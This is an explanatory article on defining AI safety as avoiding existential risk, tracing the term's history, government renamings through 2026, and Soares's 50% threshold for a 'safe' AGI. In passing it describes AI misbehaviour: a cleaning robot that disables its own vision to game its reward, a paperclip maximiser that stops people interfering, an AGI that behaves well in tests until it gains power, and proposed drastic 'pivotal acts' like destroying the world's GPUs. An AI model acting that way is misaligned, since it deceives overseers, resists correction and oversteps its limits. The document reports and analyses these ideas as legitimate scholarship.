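# Defining AI safety as the avoidance of existential risk: the case for it and the problems with it

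## What does it mean to define AI safety by existential risk?

AI safety is a field of research and policy that deals with harm from artificial intelligence. The term also describes a property, as when people ask whether a particular AI system is safe. People disagree about how much the term covers in both uses. Some researchers, funders and organisations use a narrow definition, which covers only avoiding existential risk from AI, roughly the risk that AI causes human extinction or another permanent disaster of that scale. Others use "AI safety" for preventing harm of any size, and in commercial settings it can mean little more than that a product works properly.

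People who use the term in these different ways can agree on every fact about two systems and still disagree about which is safer. One imaginary system is a railway company's chatbot. It gets one answer in five wrong, which makes passengers miss trains, but nothing it could do would threaten humanity. The other is a control system that runs electricity grids, chemical plants and laboratories on several continents. It meets its specification in all but a few cases in a million, but it has so much power over the physical world that one of those failures, or a bad instruction it follows faithfully, could end human life. Someone who judges safety by product quality will call the control system much safer, while someone who uses the narrow definition will call the chatbot safer because only the control system could cause human extinction.

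### What counts as an existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 and later revised his wording. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, applies it to any risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out prematurely, or that it will suffer "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The second half of that definition takes in a good deal. Bostrom measures potential against technological maturity, by which he means economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum, and he lists four ways of losing it:

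- Humanity goes extinct before it reaches technological maturity.
- Humanity survives but stagnates for good and never gets there.
- Humanity gets there in a form that is dismally flawed and beyond repair.
- Humanity gets there with good prospects and later ruins them.

Bostrom would count the stagnation case as an existential catastrophe even if billions of people lived somewhat better than people do today, generation after generation.

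He also classifies risks by scope and severity. Scope runs from a single person through a region and the whole globe up to all, or almost all, future generations. Severity runs from barely noticeable through endurable to "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. Existential risks are those at the top of both scales. The classification does not depend on probability, so even a very unlikely asteroid strike counts as an existential risk. Anyone who defines safety by existential risk therefore still has to decide how high a probability is too high.

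The philosopher Toby Ord has a shorter definition of an existential catastrophe, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", quoted in a survey of competing definitions by the research group Convergence Analysis. He defines an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. Convergence Analysis insists on keeping the two terms separate because writers often say "existential risk" when they mean the catastrophe itself. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts the catastrophes by the kind of future that humanity gets locked into: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world with civilisation intact but stuck in a terrible form. There is disagreement about how much potential must be lost before a catastrophe counts as existential.

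Other people use "existential risk" to mean only extinction. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) test this definition on a story in which a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible, and lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think most of the damage came earlier, when the regime became impossible to overthrow, and they want a definition that counts that as the catastrophe. They still like the simpler definition for its clarity, and advise people to say "extinction risk" when they mean extinction.

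Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, prefers to use "existential risk" only for human extinction. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a podcast interview from September 2020, he said that people disagree far less about what extinction is than about which futures would be as bad, and that computer scientists in particular have little patience with vague terms. He also did not want people working to prevent, say, an everlasting dictatorship to divide over whether it would be worse than extinction. He suggested the term "societal scale risk" for dangers of that size. But the meaning of extinction can also be unclear. The blogger jbkjr, in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, asks whether humanity would have died out if everyone had replaced themselves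 with a digital copy of their mind. Critch himself used a broader definition in a November 2020 post, where he defined "AI existential safety", his name for distinguishing this work from AI safety in general, as preventing risks from AI that are morally comparable to human extinction or worse, which would include an everlasting dictatorship.

Catastrophic risk, a related term, refers to very large harm from which humanity could still recover. Bostrom's 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, draws a similar line between "endurable" harm, after which people recover or find ways of coping, and "terminal" harm, which annihilates or irreversibly cripples them. Laws and company policies set different thresholds for catastrophic risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that their most advanced systems are safe, cites a definition that starts at "billions of dollars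 in damages or thousands of deaths". An accident that killed 5,000 people, fewer than one in a million of those now alive, would meet that threshold. Some authors also use "global catastrophic risk" to cover both existential risks and risks of recoverable harm.

### Safety, reliability and alignment

The word "safety" had an established meaning in engineering before anyone applied it to AI. Safety engineers identify hazards in engineered systems and reduce the risk of harm to an acceptable level. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) applies the same meaning to AI, defining AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI".

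In this vocabulary, a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and the risk depends on how severe and how likely the harm is. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of a hazard in which a language model writes biased text that disproportionately harms or benefits particular groups. She rates the severity as "critical", since the text might incite violence or cause serious errors in decisions about many people, and the likelihood as "occasional", between one in a thousand and one in ten. Engineers then control, monitor and record the risk, argue that what remains is tolerable, and repeat the process for as long as the system is in use. Habli stresses that "tolerable" is a social judgement. The people a system affects, or representatives such as regulators, have to weigh its risks against its benefits, and they can't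 do this by formula.

Habli gives the usual technical formula for risk, likelihood multiplied by severity. By this formula, a low failure rate is not enough to make the control system safe. If the system had a one-in-ten-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people alive, it would cause an expected 800 deaths a year. An engineer might well refuse to approve it for that reason, without any special theory of existential risk. The engineer would not automatically approve the chatbot either, because safety in Habli's sense depends on use. A tool that is wrong one time in five does little harm when people ask it about train times, but a great deal when a nurse asks it about doses.

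Reliability, which is distinct from safety, is how consistently a system does what its specification requires. A factory press that closes with the same force every four seconds, year after year, is perfectly reliable, but if it has no guard, it will crush any hand in the way while working as designed. Adding an oversensitive sensor that stops the press several times an hour for no reason would make it less reliable but much safer. Reliability and safety coincide only where the failure itself hurts people, as with brakes or a pacemaker.

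Khlaaf makes the same point about AI with two requirements for a self-driving car. The ordinary requirement is that the car must move into the correct lane before a turn. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force someone driving at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car could always meet the first requirement and still injure people by changing lanes dangerously.

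Khlaaf objects more broadly to equating safety with alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its designers or users intend. Critch calls this "intent alignment" and uses "impact alignment" for when the system succeeds. Khlaaf argues that alignment with human values is one more requirement, a statement of what somebody wants from the system, and that meeting it can lead to harm. In the podcast interview, Critch reached a related conclusion by comparing AI to pollution from cars, where each driver gets to work on time but the damage spreads over everybody. Many AI systems could each serve their owners well and together produce an outcome that none of the owners wanted. A misaligned system may therefore be only a nuisance, such as a railway chatbot that keeps recommending the bus, while an aligned one can contribute to an existential catastrophe.

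The last term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Much of the writing behind the narrow definition is about such systems. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes the field's main subject as what happens once AI is broad and powerful enough to rival humanity for control. Some authors use "AGI safety" and "AI safety" interchangeably. But the narrow definition does not strictly require AGI, because it concerns an outcome, and the kind of outcome Critch describes might come from many systems, none of them general.

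### A safe system and a field of research

The narrow definition can specify when a given AI system is safe or which research belongs to the field of AI safety. These two uses are easy to confuse.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. The paper's concerns range from immediate failures to existential threats. A narrower definition of the same type would cover only existential threats, so a system would count as safe if its probability of causing an existential catastrophe stayed below some chosen limit.

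Häggström is answering the question about the field. For him the focus on existential risk is what mainly characterises work in AI safety, while bias, deepfakes, privacy and energy use belong to a neighbouring field, AI ethics. That is a division of labour among researchers. It implies nothing about whether a biased recruitment tool is safe to use, just as a cardiologist who sends a patient to another department has not declared the patient healthy. (The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has its own definition of the research that counts as AI existential safety.)

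Critch has often heard people say that self-driving car navigation "is not really AI safety". Applied to the field, this remark only assigns the work to other specialists, but applied to systems, it implies that a car's tendency to crash has no bearing on whether the car is safe, which hardly anyone believes. jbkjr reports that Critch and his co-author David Krueger took as a premise in 2020 that the AI technologies then in use posed no existential risk. If that was right, defining a safe system as one that poses no existential risk would have counted every AI product on the market that year as safe, including any car that failed to brake for pedestrians. Researchers could still work that year in a field of AI safety defined by existential risk, because they were preparing for systems that nobody had built yet.

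The broad definition also comes in both forms. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply it to the field, counting a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Even this definition leaves out some work. For instance, a study of whether a government may legitimately hand a decision to an algorithm need not be about harm.

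Current papers use "AI safety" in ways that barely overlap. *Astra* (2026) presents 37 classes of AI safety risk for India, drawn from areas such as school education and digital lending, and expressly excludes existential and catastrophic risks as speculative in that setting. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) say that AI safety research deals mostly with problems such as misinformation, bias and system reliability, and they criticise it for neglecting emotional harm. Both descriptions differ greatly from the account of the field in Häggström's essay.

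People don't always apply the definition they give when asked. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use a distinction from philosophy between a "manifest" concept, which people take themselves to be using, and an "operative" one, which governs how they sort cases. They suspect that many AI safety researchers would accept the broad definition if shown it. Yet they say some of the same researchers still treat work on bias or privacy as marginal to the field or outside it.

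## How did "AI safety" come to have both a narrow and a broad meaning?

People worried about machines escaping human control for decades before anyone called the subject AI safety. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better ones and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces this argument from Good to the writer Vernor Vinge, who warned in 1993 that such machines could cause human extinction.

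### Friendly AI and superintelligence

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught decision theorist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Burden and colleagues, the institute first set out to build advanced AI safely, for the enormous good it might do. It later stopped trying to speed up the development of advanced AI and turned to its dangers.

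Yudkowsky called the goal "Friendly AI", meaning an AI that is generally benevolent and whose actions on the whole benefit humanity. He later proposed that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, wherever those wishes agreed. Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, wrote about "superintelligence", an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". In his best-known example, somebody tells such a system to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and stops anyone who tries to interfere, because interference would mean fewer paperclips.

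This vocabulary was poorly suited to small harms, since nobody would have called a car unfriendly for crashing. Yudkowsky expected the first AI able to improve itself to have "nearly absolute physical power over our world". The field was therefore already concerned with existential risk, the subject of the narrow definition, before it settled on the word "safety".

### The adoption of "AI safety"

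David Krueger (2026) describes what happened next in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*. Krueger has long belonged to the community worried about existential risk from AI, and was a founding research director of the British government's AI institute. He says the community adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015, and he sees this as an effort to make its worry respectable by widening the subject to include problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. He gives a 2016 paper as an example.

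That paper came from researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result when people design an AI system badly. They described five research problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, and its designers gave it a goal that mentions only the cleaning.
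- **Reward hacking.** The designers reward the robot when it finds no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object it picks up.
- **Safe exploration.** While trying out ways of mopping, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** The robot learned its trade on factory floors and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

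"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts these problems by where the design went wrong. Side effects and reward hacking come from giving the system the wrong objective. Oversight is a problem when the right objective takes too many resources to check often, and the other two problems arise from how the system learns.

The definition of an accident doesn't specify how large the harm must be. The paper's examples include a language model that produces offensive text it misclassifies as unproblematic, and an autonomous system that overloads a power grid because it wrongly detects an electricity shortage in a region. The railway chatbot and the all-powerful control system could both have accidents in this sense. The definition does exclude deliberate misuse, which Amodei and colleagues list as "abuse" near the end of the paper, under "Related Problems in Safety", along with privacy, fairness, security,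 transparency and policy.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" fits Krueger's account fairly well. It acknowledges the scenarios in which a superintelligent system pursues a badly specified goal, but says that accidents can be discussed productively without them and that they can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". It places MIRI and Bostrom's institute in a "futurist community" and describes its own approach as empirical. Still, it predicts that this work will help with risks "both short- and long-term" and that the same problems will matter more as AI becomes more capable. A computer scientist who found talk of superintelligence embarrassing could work on any of the paper's five problems without mentioning it.

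But this is weak evidence about motive. The paper says it chose the framing because practical problems make for better research, and there's no need to suppose a hidden reason. It also says that public discussions often referred to reducing accident risk as "AI safety", so the wider sense was already in use.

There is more direct evidence that people chose words for their effect. In 2017 a member of the AI safety community proposed online that the community say "AI accidents" in many of the places where it said "AI risk". The author compared the choice to that between "gun control" and "gun violence prevention", and argued that "AI risk" made newcomers think of science fiction, whereas "accidents" let them start from events they already believed in and work up to superintelligence in small steps. The examples ranged from a self-driving car crash and the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010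 to a machine that turns everything into paperclips. The author also argued that officials reluctant to raise extinction in a meeting wouldn't have to, since a discussion of accidents of every size would already include it.

The AI accidents in that proposal also included an algorithm, used by courts, that had accidentally learned to be racist. So by 2017 at least one person worried mainly about superintelligence was willing to put bias on the same scale as extinction to persuade people.

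Some readers foresaw that the term "AI safety" would cause confusion. One predicted that university departments would relabel ordinary work as AI safety if money became available, as chemists had once relabelled theirs as nanotechnology, and asked whether a student who signed up for a course on AI safety should expect robot mishaps or the alignment problem. Another thought the community would end up publicly defending the broad idea of preventing accidents while meaning something much more specific. Several years later, this confusion led people to look for new names.

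Other researchers broadened the term for reasons that had little to do with existential risk. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the 2016 problems with real cases and looks for what the technical framework does not adequately address in each. The 2016 paper had located safety problems in the design process, but much else can go wrong in the real world. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts the 2016 paper with a 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who widened safety to include monitoring AI systems and "systemic safety", the safety of the setting where people use them. Systemic safety includes defending against cyberattacks that AI makes worse.

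### New names for the narrow subject

Once "AI safety" included harms such as car crashes, people who wanted to refer specifically to extinction risk needed another term, and many switched to "alignment". Krueger wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "AI safety" had until recently been the usual name for technical work on existential risk, and that "AI alignment" had become more popular and referred more specifically to that work. The press also adopted the new term, and a TIME profile of Yudkowsky called him one of the founders of "the field of AI alignment", although he had originally used a different name for it.

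"Alignment" soon lost its specific meaning. Burden and colleagues call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, whether a person, an institution or humanity as a whole, so a shop's chatbot can be aligned with the shop. Hendrycks and his co-authors made alignment one of four problem areas within safety, so for them it was narrower than safety but had no special tie to extinction. Krueger recently met a researcher who told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". He thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

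"AI existential safety" was a more deliberate attempt to settle the meaning. Andrew Critch and Krueger put "human existential safety" in the title of their 2020 research agenda, and Critch has since explained why in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wanted to avoid "AI safety" or "some other glomarization", meaning a phrase that neither confirms nor denies what its users are worried about. He had also spent about five years urging people to drop "long-term AI safety", because it let them treat existential risk as a problem for later. Krueger makes the same complaint about the old division between "short-term" and "long-term" safety. He adds that people promoted "AI existential safety" to fight the dilution of "AI safety", which had "seemed strategically useful a few years prior".

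The new name let people say which concern was theirs. At the British institute, Krueger worked alongside another research director, Yarin Gal, who described his field as AI safety but did not use the longer name. Burden and colleagues apply the name retroactively to Good, Vinge and the early Yudkowsky, none of whom used it at the time.

Yudkowsky took up a blunter label, "AI notkilleveryoneism". *AI Notkilleveryoneism*, a blog post from 10 May 2023, appeared shortly after the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The blogger noted that the danger had suddenly become an acceptable topic. The label is hard to apply to harms such as unfair bank loans. It is also narrower than Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes a permanent dictatorship even if it kills only some people. The blogger remarked that it still felt weird to talk about stakes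 higher than everyone's death. Many people outside the community took the word as a joke, and one critic complained that Yudkowsky's campaign for it had left the movement without a name its own members would accept.

### Bletchley and the vice president's speech

Governments adopted the term "AI safety" around the time some of its earlier users were abandoning it. On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which was mainly about "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In the declaration they signed there, governments warned that these models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and also mentioned fairness, bias and privacy.

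On the summit's first day, the US vice president, Kamala Harris, spoke at the American embassy in London. A White House background note for reporters (2023) listed "Defining AI Safety" as one of her three goals. Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, began with cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons, which people call existential threats because they could endanger humanity's existence. She then asked about a pensioner who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm: "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake images and a father wrongly jailed because of biased facial recognition. She concluded that defining AI safety requires addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk".

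Harris broadened the meaning of both "safety" and "existential." In Bostrom's classification, losing a healthcare plan may be severe, but it affects only one person, so it is about as far from an existential risk as a serious harm can be. Harris judged whether a harm is existential by what it means for the person who suffers it, not by whether it threatens humanity's survival. By that standard, even defining AI safety as the avoidance of existential risk would exclude very little.

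She also announced the US AI Safety Institute, which would set standards for testing AI models. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, an article for the news site Semafor, Reed Albergotti (2024) reported that the institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

### Who changed the meaning?

The main rival to Krueger's history comes from Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. She told Albergotti, for his article, that safety had always been a broad idea. Academic researchers first worked out what safe algorithmic systems required, she said, and the trust and safety teams at technology companies built on that. In her account, the British institute then tried to narrow this work to "technical issues concerning future advanced AI systems", and Harris's speech restored the older meaning.

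The 2016 paper gives her some support. Amodei and colleagues describe a community that already studied the safety of computer-controlled physical systems and had formally verified the collision avoidance system for American aircraft. They also cite work from more than twenty years earlier on turning Isaac Asimov's fictional law that robots must not harm people into something a computer could follow. Neither project was about superintelligence. The paper also lists fairness and privacy under a heading that treats them as safety problems of some kind.

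But the same authors introduce accidents as "another class of problem", separate from privacy, security and fairness. Albergotti says that for most of the decade before 2024, the term "AI safety" was used by a small group worried about catastrophe, and that people who worked on bias or surveillance saw themselves as being in separate fields. He was arguing for a narrower use of the term, so he had a stake in this history. But Krueger, who says his own side helped widen the term, also remembers the fields as "almost entirely separate". The research Nelson describes did exist, and some of it was old, but most of it went by other names.

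Nelson's claim about Britain is half right. The government did limit its institute to advanced AI and made technical testing central to its work. But when it launched the institute at Bletchley, it promised to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the unlikely case of humanity losing control of AI altogether. So the institute was meant to cover a narrow set of systems but a fairly broad range of harms. Nelson also misremembers some details of Harris's speech. She said it covered young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers. Harris mentioned none of these, although her definition was broad enough to include them.

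Yudkowsky gave Albergotti a third explanation. He said that most people in the field of AI bias had scorned the risk of extinction, and guessed that they were now trying to broaden any term used for efforts to prevent it, in order to stop those efforts. There is little evidence for this guess. Nelson had argued in *Science* in July 2023 that making advanced AI safe also meant protecting human rights, social justice and democracy, which reads as a sincere view about what safety requires.

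The documents best support the view that the term "AI safety" widened twice, for different reasons. Between about 2015 and 2017, people worried about superintelligence extended it to ordinary accidents, partly because accidents were easier to discuss. Around 2023, officials and scholars concerned with social harms extended it to privacy, discrimination and jobs. Krueger's account explains the first change but barely covers the second. Nelson attributes the later meaning to an earlier period, when few people used the term that way.

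### From safety to security

In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, mount cyberattacks or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so this time the narrowing that Nelson had complained of a year earlier did affect which harms were covered. In June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Commerce Department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Krueger attributes the move towards "AI security" partly to political attacks on "safety" by the Trump administration and technology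 interests. "Security" was still the preferred word in June 2026, when an executive order was titled *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*.

Neither government had adopted the narrow definition. Fraud is not an existential risk, and a requirement that risks be demonstrable is hard to meet for systems that nobody has built. The new lists also consist mostly of deliberate misuse. Amodei and colleagues had excluded this from their subject in 2016, but nine years later it was central to what governments meant by making AI safe, or secure.

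International summits also changed their names. After Bletchley and a follow-up in Seoul, Paris held an AI Action Summit in 2025 and New Delhi an AI Impact Summit in 2026. The word "safety" is still in the title of the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. In it, a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio assesses the evidence. The 2026 edition deals with general-purpose AI and covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs and threats to human autonomy. The 2025 edition also had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Even without these, the report is much broader than the narrow definition. Krueger cites its index as evidence that "AI safety" still covers more than existential risk, although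 he thinks people have gone back to using the term as shorthand for existential risk.

### The White House accord and "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page, voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives included Dario Amodei, first author of the 2016 paper and by then the head of Anthropic. Zachary Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all of this.

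Under the accord quoted in the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), companies are to develop their technology "safely", with controls to ensure that it "behaves as intended". They must monitor their models' "capabilities and alignment" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.

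Those few lines combine ideas from several stages of the term's history. The worry about unintended hacking concerns accidents in the 2016 sense, and the weapons risks come from the security agenda of 2025. Researchers had once preferred the term "alignment" because it pointed to existential risk, but here it is one more thing for a company to monitor. "Behaves as intended" is closer to reliability than to safety.

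On the same day Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". A week earlier he had told the United Nations that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". For now the change affects only the name. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, the order defines SI as the same technologies that the law already calls artificial intelligence, and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a definition for Congress. The federal term is therefore much broader than Bostrom's "superintelligence", which meant a mind that outclasses the best human brains in almost everything, and would presumably include the railway chatbot.

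The American institute changed its name again to match. By October it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft from the centre about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives people to carry out a task, including a dangerous one. The centre's full name no longer includes "AI" or "safety", but CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* still describes it as a unit that evaluates advanced models "for safety and capabilities".

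## When does a single AI system count as safe under the narrow definition?

Nobody can show that a powerful AI system has no chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so anyone who applies the narrow definition to a single system has to decide how high a chance still counts as safe. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (2022), Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, follows Yudkowsky in calling an AGI safe even if the chance that its deployment kills over a billion people is as high as 50%.

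Airlines work to a very different standard. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), puts the rate of fatal accidents in modern commercial aviation at about one in 16 million flights, and such an accident usually kills a few hundred people at most. An engineer might reject the imaginary control system for power grids because it has a one-in-ten-million chance each year of killing everyone, but it would easily pass Soares's test, which sets a limit five million times as high.

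### The system must also be useful

Soares also requires the AGI to be capable enough to end what he calls the acute risk period, when one group after another could build an AGI that kills everyone. This makes the test much harder to pass. People at MIRI call an action that would end this period a "pivotal act". Commenters on the post mention two candidates, destroying the world's GPUs (the chips developers use to train AI) and building fast-running computer emulations of human brains.

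Without this condition, the railway chatbot would pass, along with every other AI product too weak to kill a billion people. Soares points out that people already know how to build AI systems that won't destroy the world. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an engineer's blog post, gives the extreme example of a system whose only possible outputs are "HotDog" and "Not HotDog". However clever the model inside is, and whatever it is thinking, the system lets it do nothing except classify pictures of food. Soares could agree that this system is safe, but it would do nothing to stop the next laboratory from building a dangerous AGI.

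He therefore thinks a team that meets the 50% limit has most likely kept its AGI too weak to be of much use. But if the AGI is strong enough for a pivotal act and still meets the limit, he thinks the team has probably solved most of the alignment problem.

### What the threshold lets through

The table applies the 50% limit to three imaginary AGIs, all useful enough to satisfy Soares's condition. Each kills either the stated number of people or nobody.

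| Chance of the disaster | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Result under the 50% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 billion | 3.2 billion | Safe |
| 100% | 900 million | 900 million | Safe |
| 51% | 1.1 billion | 561 million | Unsafe |

The only AGI that fails the test has the lowest expected number of deaths, because the test has one cut-off for probability and one for deaths and does not measure how far a system falls above or below either.

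Holding Soares to the case of 900 million certain deaths would be unfair. He quotes Yudkowsky as writing that if there are any survivors, somebody has solved alignment. Both men expect a powerful AGI either to kill everyone or to leave nearly everyone alive, so they had little reason to write a definition that handles outcomes in between well. The 40% case is harder to dismiss because it is the kind of all-or-nothing gamble they have in mind.

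The threshold also fits poorly with the usual meanings of existential risk. A disaster that killed 1.1 billion people would leave about seven billion alive, and humanity could probably recover. An AGI that set up a permanent dictatorship without killing anyone would count as safe under the threshold, although Bostrom would call the result an existential catastrophe.

### The circuit analogy

Soares explains his choice of 50% by comparing the task to finding a probabilistic circuit, which relies partly on chance and so sometimes gives the wrong answer. He writes that if a circuit is right 51% of the time, it is probably not that hard to make it right much more often.

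The standard way to do this is to run the circuit many times and take the majority answer. In *n* runs, a circuit that is right 51% of the time gives about 0.51*n* right answers on average, which is 0.01*n* more than half. The number of right answers has a standard deviation of about 0.5√*n*, so the average lead over half is about 0.02√*n* standard deviations. For the majority to be right 99% of the time, this lead has to be about 2.33 standard deviations, so √*n* must be about 116 and *n* about 13,500.

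Accuracy improves slowly at first, and after 101 runs the majority is right only about 58% of the time. A circuit that starts at 60% would need only about 130 runs to reach 99%.

A laboratory can't test whether an AGI is safe by deploying it 13,500 times and tallying the outcomes, because if the first deployment kills everyone, nobody will be left to try again.

Majority voting also works only if the runs are independent, meaning that one error doesn't make another more likely. In a comment on Soares's post, David Johnston asked whether two such AGIs, deployed in parallel universes with minor random differences, would have only a 25% chance of both killing more than a billion people. He also asked whether the 50% was Soares's own estimate or that of someone who knew as much about the AGI as anyone practically could.

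The chance that two AGIs would both kill everyone depends on whether their failures have a shared cause. Suppose that a random number used at the start of each AGI's training decides whether it spares humanity, and that half of all such numbers lead to disaster. The chance that both kill everyone is then about 25%. But suppose the developers use the same safety method for both, and they think it has a 50% chance of working. Then either both AGIs are safe or both kill everyone, so the chance that both kill everyone is 50%, and building more AGIs with that method wouldn't improve the odds.

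### Is 50% a recommendation?

Soares probably wasn't thinking of repeated deployments. On a more charitable reading, he was describing how hard the engineering is. In the passage he quotes, Yudkowsky says that practically all of the difficulty lies in making death less than certain. Soares agrees, and expects that a team that had got the risk down to 50% with a useful AGI would find it easy to reduce it dramatically before deployment. He also urged researchers to do less work on making AI more capable and to publish less of it, to allow more time to work out alignment, which suggests that he wouldn't be content with a 50% chance of killing a billion people.

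How easy the later steps would be depends on how the team got to 50%. If it understands what makes an AGI dangerous and has fixed half the problems, it can keep working on the rest. A team that got there by luck, or that says 50% only because it has no idea, may not know what to do next. Testing may not help either, if the AGI behaves well until it has enough power to do otherwise.

Someone pessimistic enough about humanity's chances could still take the number as a reason to deploy the system. Suppose humanity has a 95% chance of dying out if nobody performs a pivotal act. An AGI that has a 40% chance of killing everyone, and otherwise ends the danger for good, would cut the risk from 95% to 40%. But if humanity's chance of dying out without the AGI is only 5%, deploying it makes extinction eight times as likely. People who disagree about the danger of waiting will therefore disagree about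 whether the same system is safe, even if they agree on what it would do.

Greg Colbourn, another commenter, described how this reasoning could go wrong in a race. A team might convince itself that its AGI is safe enough for a pivotal act, and launch it because a rival is about to launch something worse. Colbourn thought the world might end that way. The rival may be reasoning the same way about its own AGI.

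### A proxy for a good future

Soares doesn't much like the word "safety", even as he defines it. His goal is for AI to bring about a future close to the best possible, and not killing everyone is one step towards it. He thinks humanity must eventually build superintelligence, so he would consider it a failure if the world stayed safe by never building it. He worries that people who talk about safety will mistake safety, which is a proxy, for the goal, or settle for building something harmless and useless.

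Some of his readers wondered whether the distinction mattered in practice. Aleksi Maunu struggled to think of a case where preventing harm from AI would conflict with a great long-term future, then suggested permanent surveillance that stops anyone from developing advanced AI. Another commenter, Linch, suggested economic stagnation. Both would prevent an AI disaster but could be terrible in the long run. But Bostrom's definition of existential risk already includes permanent stagnation, so these examples are stronger objections to a test based on deaths than to the narrow definition as Bostrom would word it.

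Maunu also saw an advantage in the proxy because people with very different moral views can agree that AI should not cause a disaster. They disagree about what a great future would be, but they will have time to argue about that once the danger is lower. A commenter, ThomasW, thought most AI researchers would find a phrase like "near optimal outcomes" meaningless and interpret it as whatever they already wanted, such as a technological utopia or an image classifier that makes no racist mistakes.

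### Safety as a continuing process

Other commenters doubted that the safety of a single system was the right thing to define. One, posting as aogara, wrote that safety is "an ongoing process that prevents bad outcomes", with layers that include monitoring, robustness and careful deployment. Rob Bensinger, Soares's colleague at MIRI, partly agreed, replying that a pivotal act would fail if it only delayed disaster, so it would have to begin a lasting process. He then asked how things could realistically go well if no single actor ever used AI to do something sudden and important.

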